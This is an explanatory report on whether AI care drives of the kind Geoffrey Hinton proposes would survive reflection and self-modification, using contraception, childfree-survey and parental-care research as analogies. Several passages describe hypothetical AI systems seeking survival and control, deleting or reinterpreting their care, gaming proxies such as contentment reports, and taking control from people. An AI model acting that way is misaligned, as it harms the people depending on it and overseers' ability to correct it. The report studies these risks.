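# Whether engineered care drives survive reflection and self-modification

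## What is an engineered care drive, and what would it mean for one to survive?

An engineered care drive is a motive that developers put into an AI system, by training or by design, so that the system protects and provides for people for their own sake. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued since 2025 that advanced AI will need a drive like this, which he compares to a mother's feeling for her baby.

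Suppose a company builds such a system to look after old people who live alone. The system talks with them, keeps track of their medicines and calls a doctor when one of them falls. Its developers trained it to care how these people fare, and it does. The company gradually gives it more technical work, until it maintains its own software. It can now find the part of itself that makes it care, learn how that part got there, and edit it. It might leave that part alone, weaken it because caring takes time, or decide that its developers had a poor idea of what care is and replace it with a better one.

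Humans are already in a somewhat similar position, because they can work out where their drives came from. Natural selection favoured some of these drives because they led to births, but people use contraception to satisfy them without having children. Yet many parents have read about evolution and love their children no less for it. Human experience therefore gives some support to both hope and worry about whether a machine's care would survive reflection.

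### How Hinton came to the idea

Hinton first used the comparison with mothers as a warning. In a Guardian article in late December 2024 about the odds that AI will wipe out humanity, he said he struggled to find cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and could cite only a baby controlling its mother. A letter in Withers and Burt (2025), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, called this "a strange outbreak of aspect blindness".

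By the following summer he had turned the example into a proposal, which he presented on August 12, 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, Hinton thought the industry planned to keep people dominant and AI submissive. He expected that plan to fail, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. He also expected any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with whatever else it is after. If people cannot stop such a system from taking over, they have to make sure it does not want to. So Hinton looked for a relationship in which the more capable party willingly serves the less capable one, and he found it in a mother and her baby. He said it was not clear to him how to build this technically,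 but that researchers had to work on it.

He explained the biology a few months later, in an interview that Zhao (2025) published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. On his account, evolution did a great deal to let the baby control the mother. She cannot bear the sound of its crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. "Control" is an odd word here, because the baby has no authority over its mother and cannot force her to do anything. It relies entirely on motives she already has, and if she lost them, it would have no other way to influence her. People who had come to depend on a superintelligent system's care would be in the same position, so it matters a great deal whether that care would last.

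Hinton told Zhao that he had held the idea for only a few months, that other people had thought of it before him, and that he had not read all the literature. But he kept returning to it. At the 2026 DiscoveryX conference in Toronto, he said that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", as BetaKit reported in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

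He does not think current systems have such a drive. In a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, which Ma (2026) summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said that these systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

The question of durability came up more openly on October 20, when Hinton spoke at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, opened with two pictures of AI. One was a tiger cub that will devour its owners when it grows up, an image Hinton was already using in the spring of 2025, as Rogelberg (2025) noted in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. The other was a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says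 Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which drew on EFE's coverage, Hinton questioned whether developers could build in protectiveness that would last once a system could rewrite its own code. He told The Telegraph at the festival that if people do not make AI systems really care about them, "we're toast".

Three days later he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture at TU Wien. TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) had announced it under the title "Is AI Like us and will it like us?" and said it would offer a new way of framing how people could coexist with superintelligent AI. *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026), from the Austrian news agency APA, reports that he called for as much effort on making AI kind as on making it clever, and for training that makes a system care more about people's welfare than about its other goals. He also criticised developers for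 training a model on everything, psychopaths included, and then suppressing the bad tendencies with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers people prefer. Hinton likened this to putting a nice coat of paint on a rusty car. He would teach a system good behaviour first and show it bad behaviour only once it can recognise that behaviour as bad.

The Tenerife remarks probably mark only a small change in Hinton's position. In December 2025 he had already granted that a superintelligent AI could change its own code, but said it would not want to, any more than most mothers would want to switch off their maternal instincts. In Tenerife he seems to have raised the same matter as a question for developers and left it open. He was still recommending the proposal that week, there and in Vienna. He probably still believes in engineered care and regards its durability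 as an unsolved problem.

### The terms

A care drive is a motive that makes an agent protect and provide for another being, the recipient, for that being's sake. A father who gets up at three in the morning because his daughter has a fever is acting on a care drive. A babysitter who gets up only because the parents are paying would look the same to an observer, but would stop if the pay stopped. This is a serious complication for AI systems, since a system that has learned to give kind answers because training rewarded them may look exactly like one that cares.

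This definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Hinton believes that AI systems are already conscious, a view that much of the scientific community rejects, according to Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*. The question of whether care would last concerns what moves the system to act and whether it continues to do so.

A care drive also differs from a set of agreed human values. Hinton told Zhao that talk of aligning AI with human values confuses him, because people's values conflict. A mother can want her child to thrive without first settling questions of moral philosophy. But a system that cared for billions of people would still face those conflicts whenever helping one person meant harming another.

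The evolved function of a drive is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. For example, selection favoured mothers who could not bear the sound of crying because babies whose mothers responded were more likely to survive and have children of their own. Such a mother wants the baby to stop hurting and is not thinking about her descendants. An engineered care drive has no evolved function in the strict sense. The nearest equivalent is the result its developers hoped to get from it, such as people staying safe and flourishing. In both cases, the agent may want something other than the effect it was selected to produce.

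An agent reflects when it examines its own motives, asking where they came from and whether to keep acting on them. For example, a woman might notice that she gives to a charity mainly because its posters show children's faces, and ask herself whether that is a good enough reason. An AI system could use a description of its own training to examine its motives in the same way.

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own motives, reasoning or code. People can do this crudely, for example by taking a drug that dulls a craving for alcohol. A software system could in principle do it directly, by editing its code or the numerical weights that training produced. The term also covers changes to a successor, such as when a system picks the training data for the next model that will take over its work, even if it doesn't change its own code or weights.

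A motive has reflective stability if an agent able to examine and change it would keep it. An honest man offered a pill that would let him lie without discomfort would probably refuse it, because he can see that he would then tell lies, so his honesty is reflectively stable. A smoker's craving usually is not, since many smokers would readily take a pill to get rid of it. A stable motive need not be good, since someone who lives for revenge may also refuse a pill that would remove the desire for it.

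### Five things that can happen to a care drive

A system can lose its concern for people in several ways, some of which leave the care drive itself in place. People who ask whether a care drive would survive often imagine only one of them, in which the system deletes that concern in a single event.

| What happens | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The drive is kept | A mother learns how hormones shaped her attachment to her son and looks after him as before. | A system studies its own training, finds where its concern for patients came from, and leaves it alone. |
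| It is kept, but its function is defeated | A couple who want no children enjoy sex and use contraception. | A system that wants to see people content turns to simulated people, who are easier to please, while the real ones go short. |
| It is kept, but reinterpreted | A father who wants the best for his daughter decides that this means choosing her career for her. | A system that wants people to be safe concludes that they are safest when they decide nothing important. |
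| It is knowingly removed | A surgeon who finds that pity makes her hands shake trains herself out of it. | A system finds that its concern for people slows its research and deletes it. |
| It drifts away without a decision | A man never resolves to drop an old friend, but after twenty years abroad he has stopped thinking about him. | Developers retrain a caring system to write code faster, and its concern for users weakens although nobody meant it to. |

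A defeated function and a reinterpreted drive can look alike from outside, because in both cases the system still cares, yet people are worse off. The difference is whether the system's idea of care has changed. The system with the simulated people still seeks contentment but has found an easier way to produce it. The system that takes over people's decisions has changed its view of what safety requires.

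In his Atlantic interview, as Ma relates it, Hinton imagined an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. On this view, more intelligence helps a system interpret its goals as people meant them. But Hinton added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. Such a system could therefore take control while remaining benevolent.

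He expects care to last because a caring agent would not want to stop caring. That reason applies when the agent knowingly removes the drive, but to hardly any other case in the table. Drift involves no choice, so the agent's preferences make no difference to it. An agent may also fiercely guard a drive that has lost its function or acquired a new meaning. Reflective stability is therefore only part of survival. For the recipients, a care drive has survived if the system still has the motive and the motive still leads it to protect and provide for those actual people. Only the first row of the table meets both conditions.

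The rows can also follow one another. Drift might weaken a drive to the point where the system no longer minds removing it.

### Two neighbouring questions

People arguing about Hinton's proposal often conflate whether anyone can build care into an AI system, whether the care would last, and whether being cared for in this way would be good for people. This report is about whether the care would last.

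Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. He would hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails, the most important of which he considers to be submission to humans and empathy. *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes his LinkedIn post, in which he likens these guardrails to instincts or drives in animals. Hinton, however, expects submission to fail. LeCun's design puts such drives in a component called the intrinsic cost module, whose output the agent tries to keep low over the long run. An excerpt in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* gives an example in which the module could register a low cost when the system perceives joy in nearby humans, to motivate empathy.

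Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who runs the startup World Labs, told CNN the day after the Ai4 talk that Hinton's idea of AI mothers was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and Egan quotes her as saying that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to let go of their dignity. Her concern about agency also applies to Hinton's reason for preferring AI mothers to AI assistants, which is that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". A TechCentral.ie columnist who quoted that line objected that the metaphor is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine.

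Both questions bear on survival. A drive that training spreads thinly through a network may be easier to lose than one in a fixed component, at least until the system learns to edit that component. If Li is right about dignity, a care drive that nobody can remove would be worse than one that wears off.

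## What do people override when they use contraception or choose not to have children?

People who doubt that an AI system would go on caring often point to contraception. They argue that if humans can override their evolved drives, a system far cleverer than its developers might override its care drive just as easily. Whether the comparison works depends on what people override when they use contraception.

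A woman might use the pill through her twenties, have a son at thirty-two and choose sterilisation three years later. Contraception lowers her genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of her genes that reach later generations through her own children and those of her relatives. It lets her choose when to act on her wish to have a child and when to stop. It doesn't change her sexual desire or her care for her son, though it may leave her more time for him.

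### Fitness and desire

Almost nobody wants genetic fitness as such. A man who did would donate to sperm banks for as long as they accepted him, and would even pay to do so. Very few men do this, and most would find the idea odd rather than tempting. A couple who decide against a third child probably lower their fitness, but they don't override a desire for it, because they never had one.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that animals lack this desire because they can't learn from their fitness. The results of good or bad behaviour arrive months or years too late, and many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. Selection instead favoured brains with many narrower motives, each responding to something the animal can perceive.

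In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of creatures that learn from reward. The creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each had one network that chose its actions and another, fixed for life by its simulated genes, that scored its situation as good or bad. A creature learned to do whatever earned a high score, and it received no information about its fitness. If its scoring network gave high scores to predators, it learned to approach them and died. Over the generations, selection changed what the creatures found rewarding, but none of them had fitness as a goal.

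Sexual desire is one of these narrower motives, and modern contraception lets people satisfy it without causing pregnancy. UN DESA (2025), the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs, counted 871 million users of modern methods such as pills, implants and injections in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. Nearly 78% of women aged 15 to 49 who want to avoid pregnancy now use a modern method. Most people who use contraception would not need it if they had lost interest in sex, so the drive has survived even though they block its evolved function. They also know what that function is, and the knowledge doesn't seem to put them off.

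Natural selection may eventually respond to reliable contraception, which is only a few generations old. Miller points out that mating motives need some resistance to what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent gets a reward without producing the result the reward normally tracks. If the wish for children is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants, and it may become more common. But that would take a very long time and would not change the motives of anyone alive today.

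The world's total fertility rate has fallen from around 5 in the 1960s to 2.2, according to UN DESA's *World Fertility 2024* (2025). This rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the current rate for women of that age. A population with low mortality and no migration needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size, and more than two thirds of people live in countries below that level. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that the world as a whole has already dropped below it, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026).

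These figures are poor evidence about what people want. A woman who would like three children but can afford only one lowers the fertility rate as much as a woman who wanted only one. Women who delay having children also lower the rate temporarily, even if they eventually have as many. In 1994, mothers' average age at childbirth was under 30 in every country with fertility below 2.1. By 2024, it was over 30 in two thirds of such countries.

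### How many people choose not to have children?

The psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal of Michigan State University have done much of the survey research on people who don't want children. They use the word "childfree" for adults who neither have children nor want any. Neal and Neal (2026), in *The spatial distribution of the U.S. childfree population*, counted people as childfree only if they answered no to all three of these questions: whether they had ever had biological or adopted children, whether they planned to, and whether they wished they had or could have.

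This definition leaves out "childless" people, who wanted children but could not have them, "not yet parents," who plan to have them, and people who are undecided. An infertile woman who doesn't want children is childfree, because the definition depends on whether she wants them. Being childfree can also be temporary, since a woman who doesn't want children at 25 may be a mother at 35.

Estimates of the childfree share depend heavily on the population surveyed and the wording of the question. *Sample, time, and wording effects on estimating the prevalence of childfree adults* (Neal and Neal, 2024) found that surveys in Japan produce a higher share when they ask whether people expect to have children than when they ask whether people want them. Estimates published before that study ranged from 2.2% to 27%. Figures for poorer countries are hard to compare because some surveys cover only married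 women, so *Prevalence and predictors of childfree people in developing countries* (Neal and Neal, 2025) concentrated on young single women. Verasight's *Roughly a quarter of Americans say they're childfree by choice* (2026) also excluded anyone who had raised a stepchild.

| Who | When | Childfree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US non-parents aged 15–44 | 2002 | 13.8% | Neal and Neal |
| US non-parents aged 15–44 | 2023 | 29.4% | Neal and Neal |
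| All adults in California | 2024 | 22% | Neal and Neal |
| All adults in Louisiana | 2024 | 9.4% | Neal and Neal |
| All US adults | 2026 | 23.4% | Verasight |
| Adults aged 18–50 in Japan | 2020 | 5.64% | Neal and Neal |
| Single women aged 15–29 in Papua New Guinea | 2014–2023 | 15.6% | Neal and Neal |
| Single women aged 15–29 in Liberia | 2014–2023 | 0.3% | Neal and Neal |

The American increase is probably real, since the first two figures come from the same long-running national survey. Infertility doesn't explain it. Zachary Neal said in Michigan State University's *MSU study finds number of US nonparents who never want children* (2025) that the childless group is small and has been stable for years. If people were only postponing children, a growing share of non-parents would still plan to have them, but that share fell from 79% to 59% over the same period.

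Many people have fewer children than they wanted, though. UNFPA (2025), the UN's population fund, found in a 14-country survey that one in five people do not expect to have the number of children they want, and it blamed economic and social barriers rather than a rejection of parenthood. UN News (2025) reported that 39% of people in the same survey named money as the main reason for having fewer children than they would like. This doesn't contradict the American figures, because a father of one who wanted three would count in UNFPA's group but not in the Neals'.

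### Why people decline, and whom they care for instead

People can override a wish for children only if they feel that wish. A man who longed for children but decided against them for the sake of his career has done so, while a childless man who never wanted them has not. These two cases have very different implications for a care drive, and the surveys only partly separate them.

In Pew Research Center's *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children* (2024), 38% of childless people aged 50 and over said they had once wanted children, and 32% said they never had. Pew also found that among people under 50 who thought they were unlikely to have children, 57% said a major reason was that they just didn't want to, compared with 31% of the older group. Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024) reports that 44% of the younger group wanted to focus on other things.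 People could give more than one reason.

People who say "I just don't want to" have children may never have had the wish, or they may have decided against it after years of arguing with themselves. *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults* (Neal and Neal, 2022) found that most childfree adults reported deciding early in life. This suggests that many of them had no strong wish to overcome, since few people reason their way out of a powerful drive when young. But these reports rely on memory, and people tend to remember having always held their present views. Upbringing may also matter. PsyPost describes a study in which people who were emotionally distant from their own parents were more likely to be childfree, although this correlation can't show that the distance caused the choice.

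The philosopher Anna Smajdor gives reflection a larger role in *The End of Human Reproduction?* (2024). She argues that once women are free of economic, social and biological compulsion, "they need reasons to have babies", and that many will look for such reasons and not find enough. She also doubts that the usual biological accounts of a need to reproduce are adequate. She notes that women with more education have fewer children even in Scandinavia, where policy is generous to mothers. This fits her argument, but it doesn't show that reflection weakens the wish for a child. Education may instead give women who never had that wish the means to avoid having children.

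If Smajdor is right, past generations may not have needed much of a wish for children, because sexual desire produced babies and parental care kept them alive. There would then have been little selection for a strong, separate wish to become a parent. This is speculative, but it would explain why, now that people can choose, they give up having children more readily than they give up sex or the children they already have.

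The survey evidence that adults without children redirect their care to relatives, pupils, patients or pets is weak. Large majorities of the older childless adults in Pew's survey reported being close to at least one niece or nephew, according to Deseret News (2024). But this doesn't show that they look after these relatives, and plenty of parents are close to nieces and nephews too. People with large families also teach, nurse and keep dogs, just as childless people do. To show that people redirect their care, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and measure the time and money they spend on others.

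Choosing to remain childless also doesn't deprive an existing child of care. Parents who withhold care from a living child are much closer to what people fear from an AI system, and we can't learn about those parents from counts of contraceptive users and childfree adults.

### Two readings of the analogy

Writers on evolution and AI have drawn nearly opposite lessons from these facts. The biologist Richard Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that humans, alone on earth, can rebel against their genes. In notes to the 1989 edition, he gave contraception as a small, everyday example. On this reading, a sufficiently intelligent agent can see what shaped it and choose not to follow it.

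Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, used the same example in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Natural selection worked on a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, for a very long time, yet it produced minds that don't pursue fitness. This did little harm to fitness while people lived roughly as their ancestors had, but then technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky expects that AI systems trained on one criterion will similarly acquire some other goal that happens to score well, and that the difference will become obvious only when the systems are capable enough for it to be dangerous.

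These two arguments differ slightly. Dawkins describes a rebellion, which suggests that people had a master and threw it off. In Yudkowsky's, nobody rebels, because people never wanted fitness in the first place, and greater intelligence gives them new ways to get what they do want. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect people to lose any of the drives they were born with, including their desire for sex and their love for their children.

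Miller argues that an animal's brain is something like a superintelligence compared with a strand of DNA, yet animals mostly behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce. He credits this to the many specific motives that selection has built, which often conflict and which no single master goal controls. Humans also do fairly well if one counts gene copies, since there were 8.2 billion people in 2024 (UN DESA, *World Population Prospects 2024*). But Miller is not optimistic about AI, because the animals alive now descend from the few whose motives worked, after selection discarded an enormous number of failures, and developers working on a superintelligent system may not have many attempts.

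In essays from 2022 and 2023, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner objected to using evolution as the comparison and argued that people should look instead at how a human acquires values within one lifetime. Selection filtered genomes rather than training individual brains, and a genome sets up a brain that then learns from its own rewards and experiences. A child who learns to love her brother usually goes on loving him. If training an AI system resembles that kind of learning, the human record looks fairly encouraging. Pope added that a developer adjusts the network that will later act, which gives much finer control than choosing which genomes get copied.

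Miller thinks that Pope and Turner's theory leaves too much to learning and too little to inborn motives. The disagreement matters for engineered care because, if human care depends on a lot of specialised inherited machinery, developers who reward a system for kind behaviour may get something much less dependable than a parent's love. They have a better chance of getting something as dependable if human care comes mostly from learning with fairly simple rewards.

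Yudkowsky's side can reasonably reply to Pope that a developer who can adjust every weight in a network may still not know which motive the adjustments have produced, because different motives may lead to the same training score. Finer control therefore helps only if the developer can tell care from something that resembles it.

Miller, Pope and Turner have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether agents keep their drives. Intelligent agents who use contraception still pursue what they care about, with better tools, and no longer produce an effect they never cared about. But Yudkowsky is right that an agent's designer may have been counting on that effect.

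### What carries over to AI

A developer who gives a system a proxy for care should expect it to preserve the proxy rather than the purpose it was chosen for. Suppose a company wants its system to help old people live well, and trains it by rewarding it whenever they report that they are content. If the system comes to want contented reports, it may defend that motive for as long as it runs, much as people keep their sexual desire when they use contraception. It could still fail the people it looks after if it found an easier way to get those reports than helping them live well.

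Developers have an advantage that natural selection lacked. Turner has argued that a genome can't directly specify the concepts a brain will learn later, so it could not have built in a desire for anything as abstract as fitness. Developers can describe what they want in plain language to a system that already understands it. They might train it to care about old people living well, rather than about old people saying they are content. This could bring the proxy much closer to its purpose.

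However, people can understand a purpose without adopting it. Biologists have understood inclusive fitness since the 1960s and teach it to thousands of students a year, but the students still want what they wanted before and don't try to maximise their own fitness. An AI system could likewise describe perfectly what its developers had hoped for and have no motive to bring it about. The developers would have to make the purpose itself the system's motive, and explaining it once the system was finished would probably be too late.

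Chosen childlessness also suggests that caring for a child who exists and wanting there to be children are separate motives, and that a person can fully have the first without the second. A proposal modelled on mothers could easily miss this distinction. A system might be completely devoted to everyone now alive but indifferent to whether anyone is born after them. Developers who want there to be people in two hundred years would also have to give the system a concern for whether future people exist.

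## How firmly does parental care hold once there is a child?

Hinton's proposal concerns people who already exist, so parents with a living child are a better comparison for it than couples who decide against having one. Most of these parents provide for the child for many years. Some abandon it, and in certain times and places a great many have. In the best-documented cases this happened soon after birth, before the parent had become attached. It is much harder to find parents who loved a child for years, thought it over and decided to stop.

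### How care starts and what keeps it going

Among virgin females, rats usually ignore pups and wild house mice usually attack them. As mothers, both carry pups to a nest, groom them and crouch over them. Much of this change happens before birth, though biologists have usually credited it to the hormones of birth.

In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) studied laboratory mice, in which even virgin females often show some care. They gave ten females pups at intervals before, during and after pregnancy and timed how long each took to carry one back to the nest. Virgins averaged about 478 seconds, while females on day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth, averaged about 40. Females without ovaries met pups just as often but didn't improve in this way, so practice can't explain the difference.

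The team then looked for where the hormones act. The medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain, is critical for parental behaviour in rodents, and about a fifth of its neurons make a signalling molecule called galanin. In groups of 5 to 13 mice, the researchers deleted these neurons' receptors for one of two pregnancy hormones, estradiol or progesterone. The deletion did not change how virgins behaved, but pregnancy no longer made the mice quicker to fetch pups or more inclined to crouch over them. Their parental behaviour was still impaired after they gave birth, so the hormones of birth did not make up for the effects missed during pregnancy.

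Estradiol made the neurons quieter at rest and easier to excite, but these changes faded within weeks of the birth. Progesterone made the neurons grow new connections, which were still there a month after the birth, when hormone levels had returned to normal. Most of the changes in behaviour also lasted. In these mice, then, pregnancy hormones were needed to set up the mother's care but not to keep it going.

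Damage to the circuit, however, can impair or end parental care. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that destroying the galanin neurons severely impaired parental behaviour in both sexes, while activating them with light stopped virgin males from attacking pups. Rat and sheep mothers with damage to certain core brain regions lose interest in their young altogether, according to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*.

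Some of the same chemistry is at work in human mothers, though nobody can run such experiments on them, and fetching a pup is much simpler than raising a child. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy (2001), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, describes how a baby's sucking releases oxytocin, a hormone that relaxes the mother, and raises her prolactin, which seems to make birds and rodents more protective. If she is away from the baby too long, the pressure of her milk becomes uncomfortable. Contact also seems to be rewarding. *Links Between the Neurobiology of Oxytocin and Human Musicality* reports that mothers with a secure attachment to their babies had a larger rise in oxytocin when interacting with them, and more activity in the brain's reward centres.

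Crying affects mothers too, and hormones influence how strongly. *A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness* describes an experiment in which mothers with postnatal depression rated recorded cries as more urgent after a nasal spray of oxytocin than after a placebo. Hinton is therefore roughly right about how a baby controls its mother, although hearing a cry as urgent doesn't force her to respond.

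### Care without pregnancy

Parental care can begin without pregnancy. Virgin female rats start to look after pups after spending enough time with them. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* notes that males begin to retrieve pups after mating and living with a female. Human adoptive parents raise children without hormonal preparation. *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period* concludes that the changes of pregnancy are neither necessary nor sufficient for devoted mothering. It cites foster mothers whose oxytocin levels correlated with their caregiving and with their brains' response to the foster child, much as in biological mothers.

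Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014), in *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, compared 89 first-time parents: mothers who did most of the care, fathers who did less of it, and gay fathers raising a baby without a mother. In brain scans taken as the parents responded to infants, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and vigilance, responded about as strongly in the gay fathers as in the mothers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had a stronger link between the amygdala and a region involved in understanding other people. *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* found no difference in behaviour, oxytocin or brain activity between the gay fathers who had adopted and those who were biological parents.

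One round of scans can't show whether looking after a baby produces the response, because fathers who respond strongly to babies may also choose to spend more time with them. PsyPost's *First time fathers show distinct brain responses to their own babies* describes a more recent study that found no relation between fathers' brain responses and the time they had spent as the main carer, which surprised the researchers. Repeated scans are more informative. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* describes a study of 16 fathers whose grey matter grew in some regions, including the hypothalamus and the amygdala, and shrank in others over the baby's first few months. The sample is small, and a change in brain volume is weak evidence of a change in devotion.

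The better evidence comes from how people raise children. Hrdy reports that among the Efé, a foraging people of Central Africa, babies have an average of fourteen caretakers, and by eighteen weeks they spend 60% of the day with people other than their mothers. She argues that human mothers have always relied on such help, because a child needs far more food than one forager can gather. If she is right, people of both sexes and all ages needed to be able to grow fond of a child they had not given birth to.

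### Why selection made care depend on circumstances

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. Hamilton's rule is that it does so when

r × B > C

where r is the relatedness of the two, meaning roughly the share of genes they have in common through recent descent, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and C is the number the helper gives up. For example, full sisters have a relatedness of 0.5. If a woman has one child fewer and this lets her sister raise three more, then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the help.

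A mother also has a relatedness of 0.5 to each of her children, including those she has not had yet. Suppose nursing a newborn through a hard winter raises its chance of growing up by 0.3, but wears the mother out and reduces her expected number of later children by 0.2. The gain is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so selection favours nursing. Now suppose her own mother has died and nobody else will help. Nursing might then raise the baby's chance by only 0.2 and reduce her expected number of later children by 0.3. The gain falls to 0.10 and the loss rises to 0.15, so selection favours giving the baby up.

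In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that the calculation gives a different result for the baby. Its relatedness to itself is 1, but to a future full sibling only 0.5. In the bad winter it gains 0.2 from being nursed and loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 through the sibling, so selection favours a baby that keeps demanding milk after its mother would do better to stop. In general, the baby benefits from further care until its full siblings lose twice as much as it gains.

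Selection gave mothers feelings that respond to hunger, exhaustion and the presence of helpers. These feelings produce roughly the behaviour that this arithmetic favours, though no mother calculates it. Selection also gave babies ways to influence their mothers. Hrdy lists plumpness, long gazes and early smiles, which other apes' babies do not display. Human faces and cries did not evolve alongside AI systems, so they would influence such a system only as far as its developers had made it responsive to them.

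Animals behave much as the theory predicts. In a long study of wild prairie dogs, mothers abandoned about 10% of litters at birth, and these mothers tended to be underweight. Tamarins, small South American monkeys that often bear twins, need helpers to carry the young. Hrdy cites decades of records from a captive colony in which mothers had a 12% chance of abandoning their infants if they had older offspring to help, and a 57% chance if they had no help. Mothers who abandoned their infants usually did so within 72 hours. Most other monkeys and apes seldom abandon their young, and in many thousands of hours of observation no scientist has reported a wild mother deliberately injuring her own infant.

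### When parents withhold care

In 1780, according to police statistics that Hrdy cites, 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in Paris were nursed by a woman other than their mother. Most of their parents sent them to wet nurses in the countryside, where at least a quarter died. Thousands of other babies went to foundling homes each year. By 1781, nearly 86% of the infants in Paris's foundling hospitals died within a year. The historians Elisabeth Badinter and Edward Shorter took this as evidence that mother love comes from culture rather than instinct.

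Hrdy thinks they misread it. Babies abandoned at birth had a 10–20% chance of survival for much of this period. Half a year with a nurse cost about 40 livres, roughly two months of an artisan's wages, and doubled the baby's chances. A full year cost 90 livres and raised them to 60%. Parents who wanted to be rid of a child had no reason to spend this money. Hrdy concludes that most of them needed the mother's labour to keep a shop or workshop going and bought the best care they could afford. Her explanation is convincing for the families who paid nurses, but less so for those who left babies at the foundling homes.

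An episode at La Maternité, a charity hospital in Paris, suggests what happened in many of those cases. In 1831, 24% of the women who gave birth there left their babies at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then forced one group of poor mothers to stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and the share who abandoned their babies fell to 10%. Hrdy sees two systems at work in these women: a conscious judgement that they could not afford a child, and an attachment that grew through touch and nursing. For some of them, a week was enough for the attachment to outweigh the judgement. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a mother in a similar position who decides to give up her child and finds that she cannot.

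The episode was not a careful experiment. The reformers may have shamed some women into keeping their babies, and Hrdy concedes that nobody knows what became of the mothers and babies. But the episode fits the pattern in tamarins, whose mothers also give up their young mainly in the first three days.

The best-known modern case comes from the Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in north-east Brazil where Nancy Scheper-Hughes first arrived in December 1964 (*No More Angel-Babies on the Alto*, 2013). In writings from the 1980s onwards, she argued that very poor mothers who expected some of their babies to die held back from those who seemed weak or passive. She wrote in the New Internationalist (1994) that mothers sometimes turned away from "ill-fated babies" and that their neglect could play a final part in the death. She also rejected the idea that these women lacked love, and looked for an account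 between automatic bonding and no bond at all.

Scheper-Hughes's critics have disputed both the facts and her interpretation of them. Nations (2015), in *Cumbered Cries*, quotes the reply that the same mothers did bond with some of their children and kept them alive, which counts against a general incapacity for love. *Cumbered Cries* analyses 316 interviews about childhood deaths in the neighbouring state of Ceará and looks closely at 58 accounts by grieving mothers. These interviews make it unsafe to treat a lack of visible grief as a lack of attachment. They don't refute Scheper-Hughes, though, because they come from a different place and a later time, and a mother who had neglected a baby might not tell an interviewer.

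Expecting a child to die doesn't always keep a mother from becoming attached. Hrdy describes Nisa, a !Kung woman from southern Africa. Among Nisa's people, half of all children died before adulthood. All five of her own children died, and she said she "almost died of the pain".

### Can a parent decide to stop caring?

A mother who leaves her baby at a foundling home on its second day may never have formed a care drive towards it. If a mother instead raises her son until he is six, concludes that her love for him is only a trick of evolution and stops looking after him, she has rejected a care drive that she had. People who worry that AI systems will outgrow their care have something like the second case in mind.

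No survey seems to count such parents, and the evidence about them is indirect. Fathers who stop paying for their children are probably the largest group of parents who withdraw care. In 2001, Hrdy cited a White House figure of $34 billion a year in unpaid child support in the United States. Some of these fathers had never lived with their children, and some could not pay. Others had been close to a child and lost touch after a separation. They seem to have drifted away rather than decided on reflection to stop caring, which suggests that attachment formed through contact can weaken when the contact ends.

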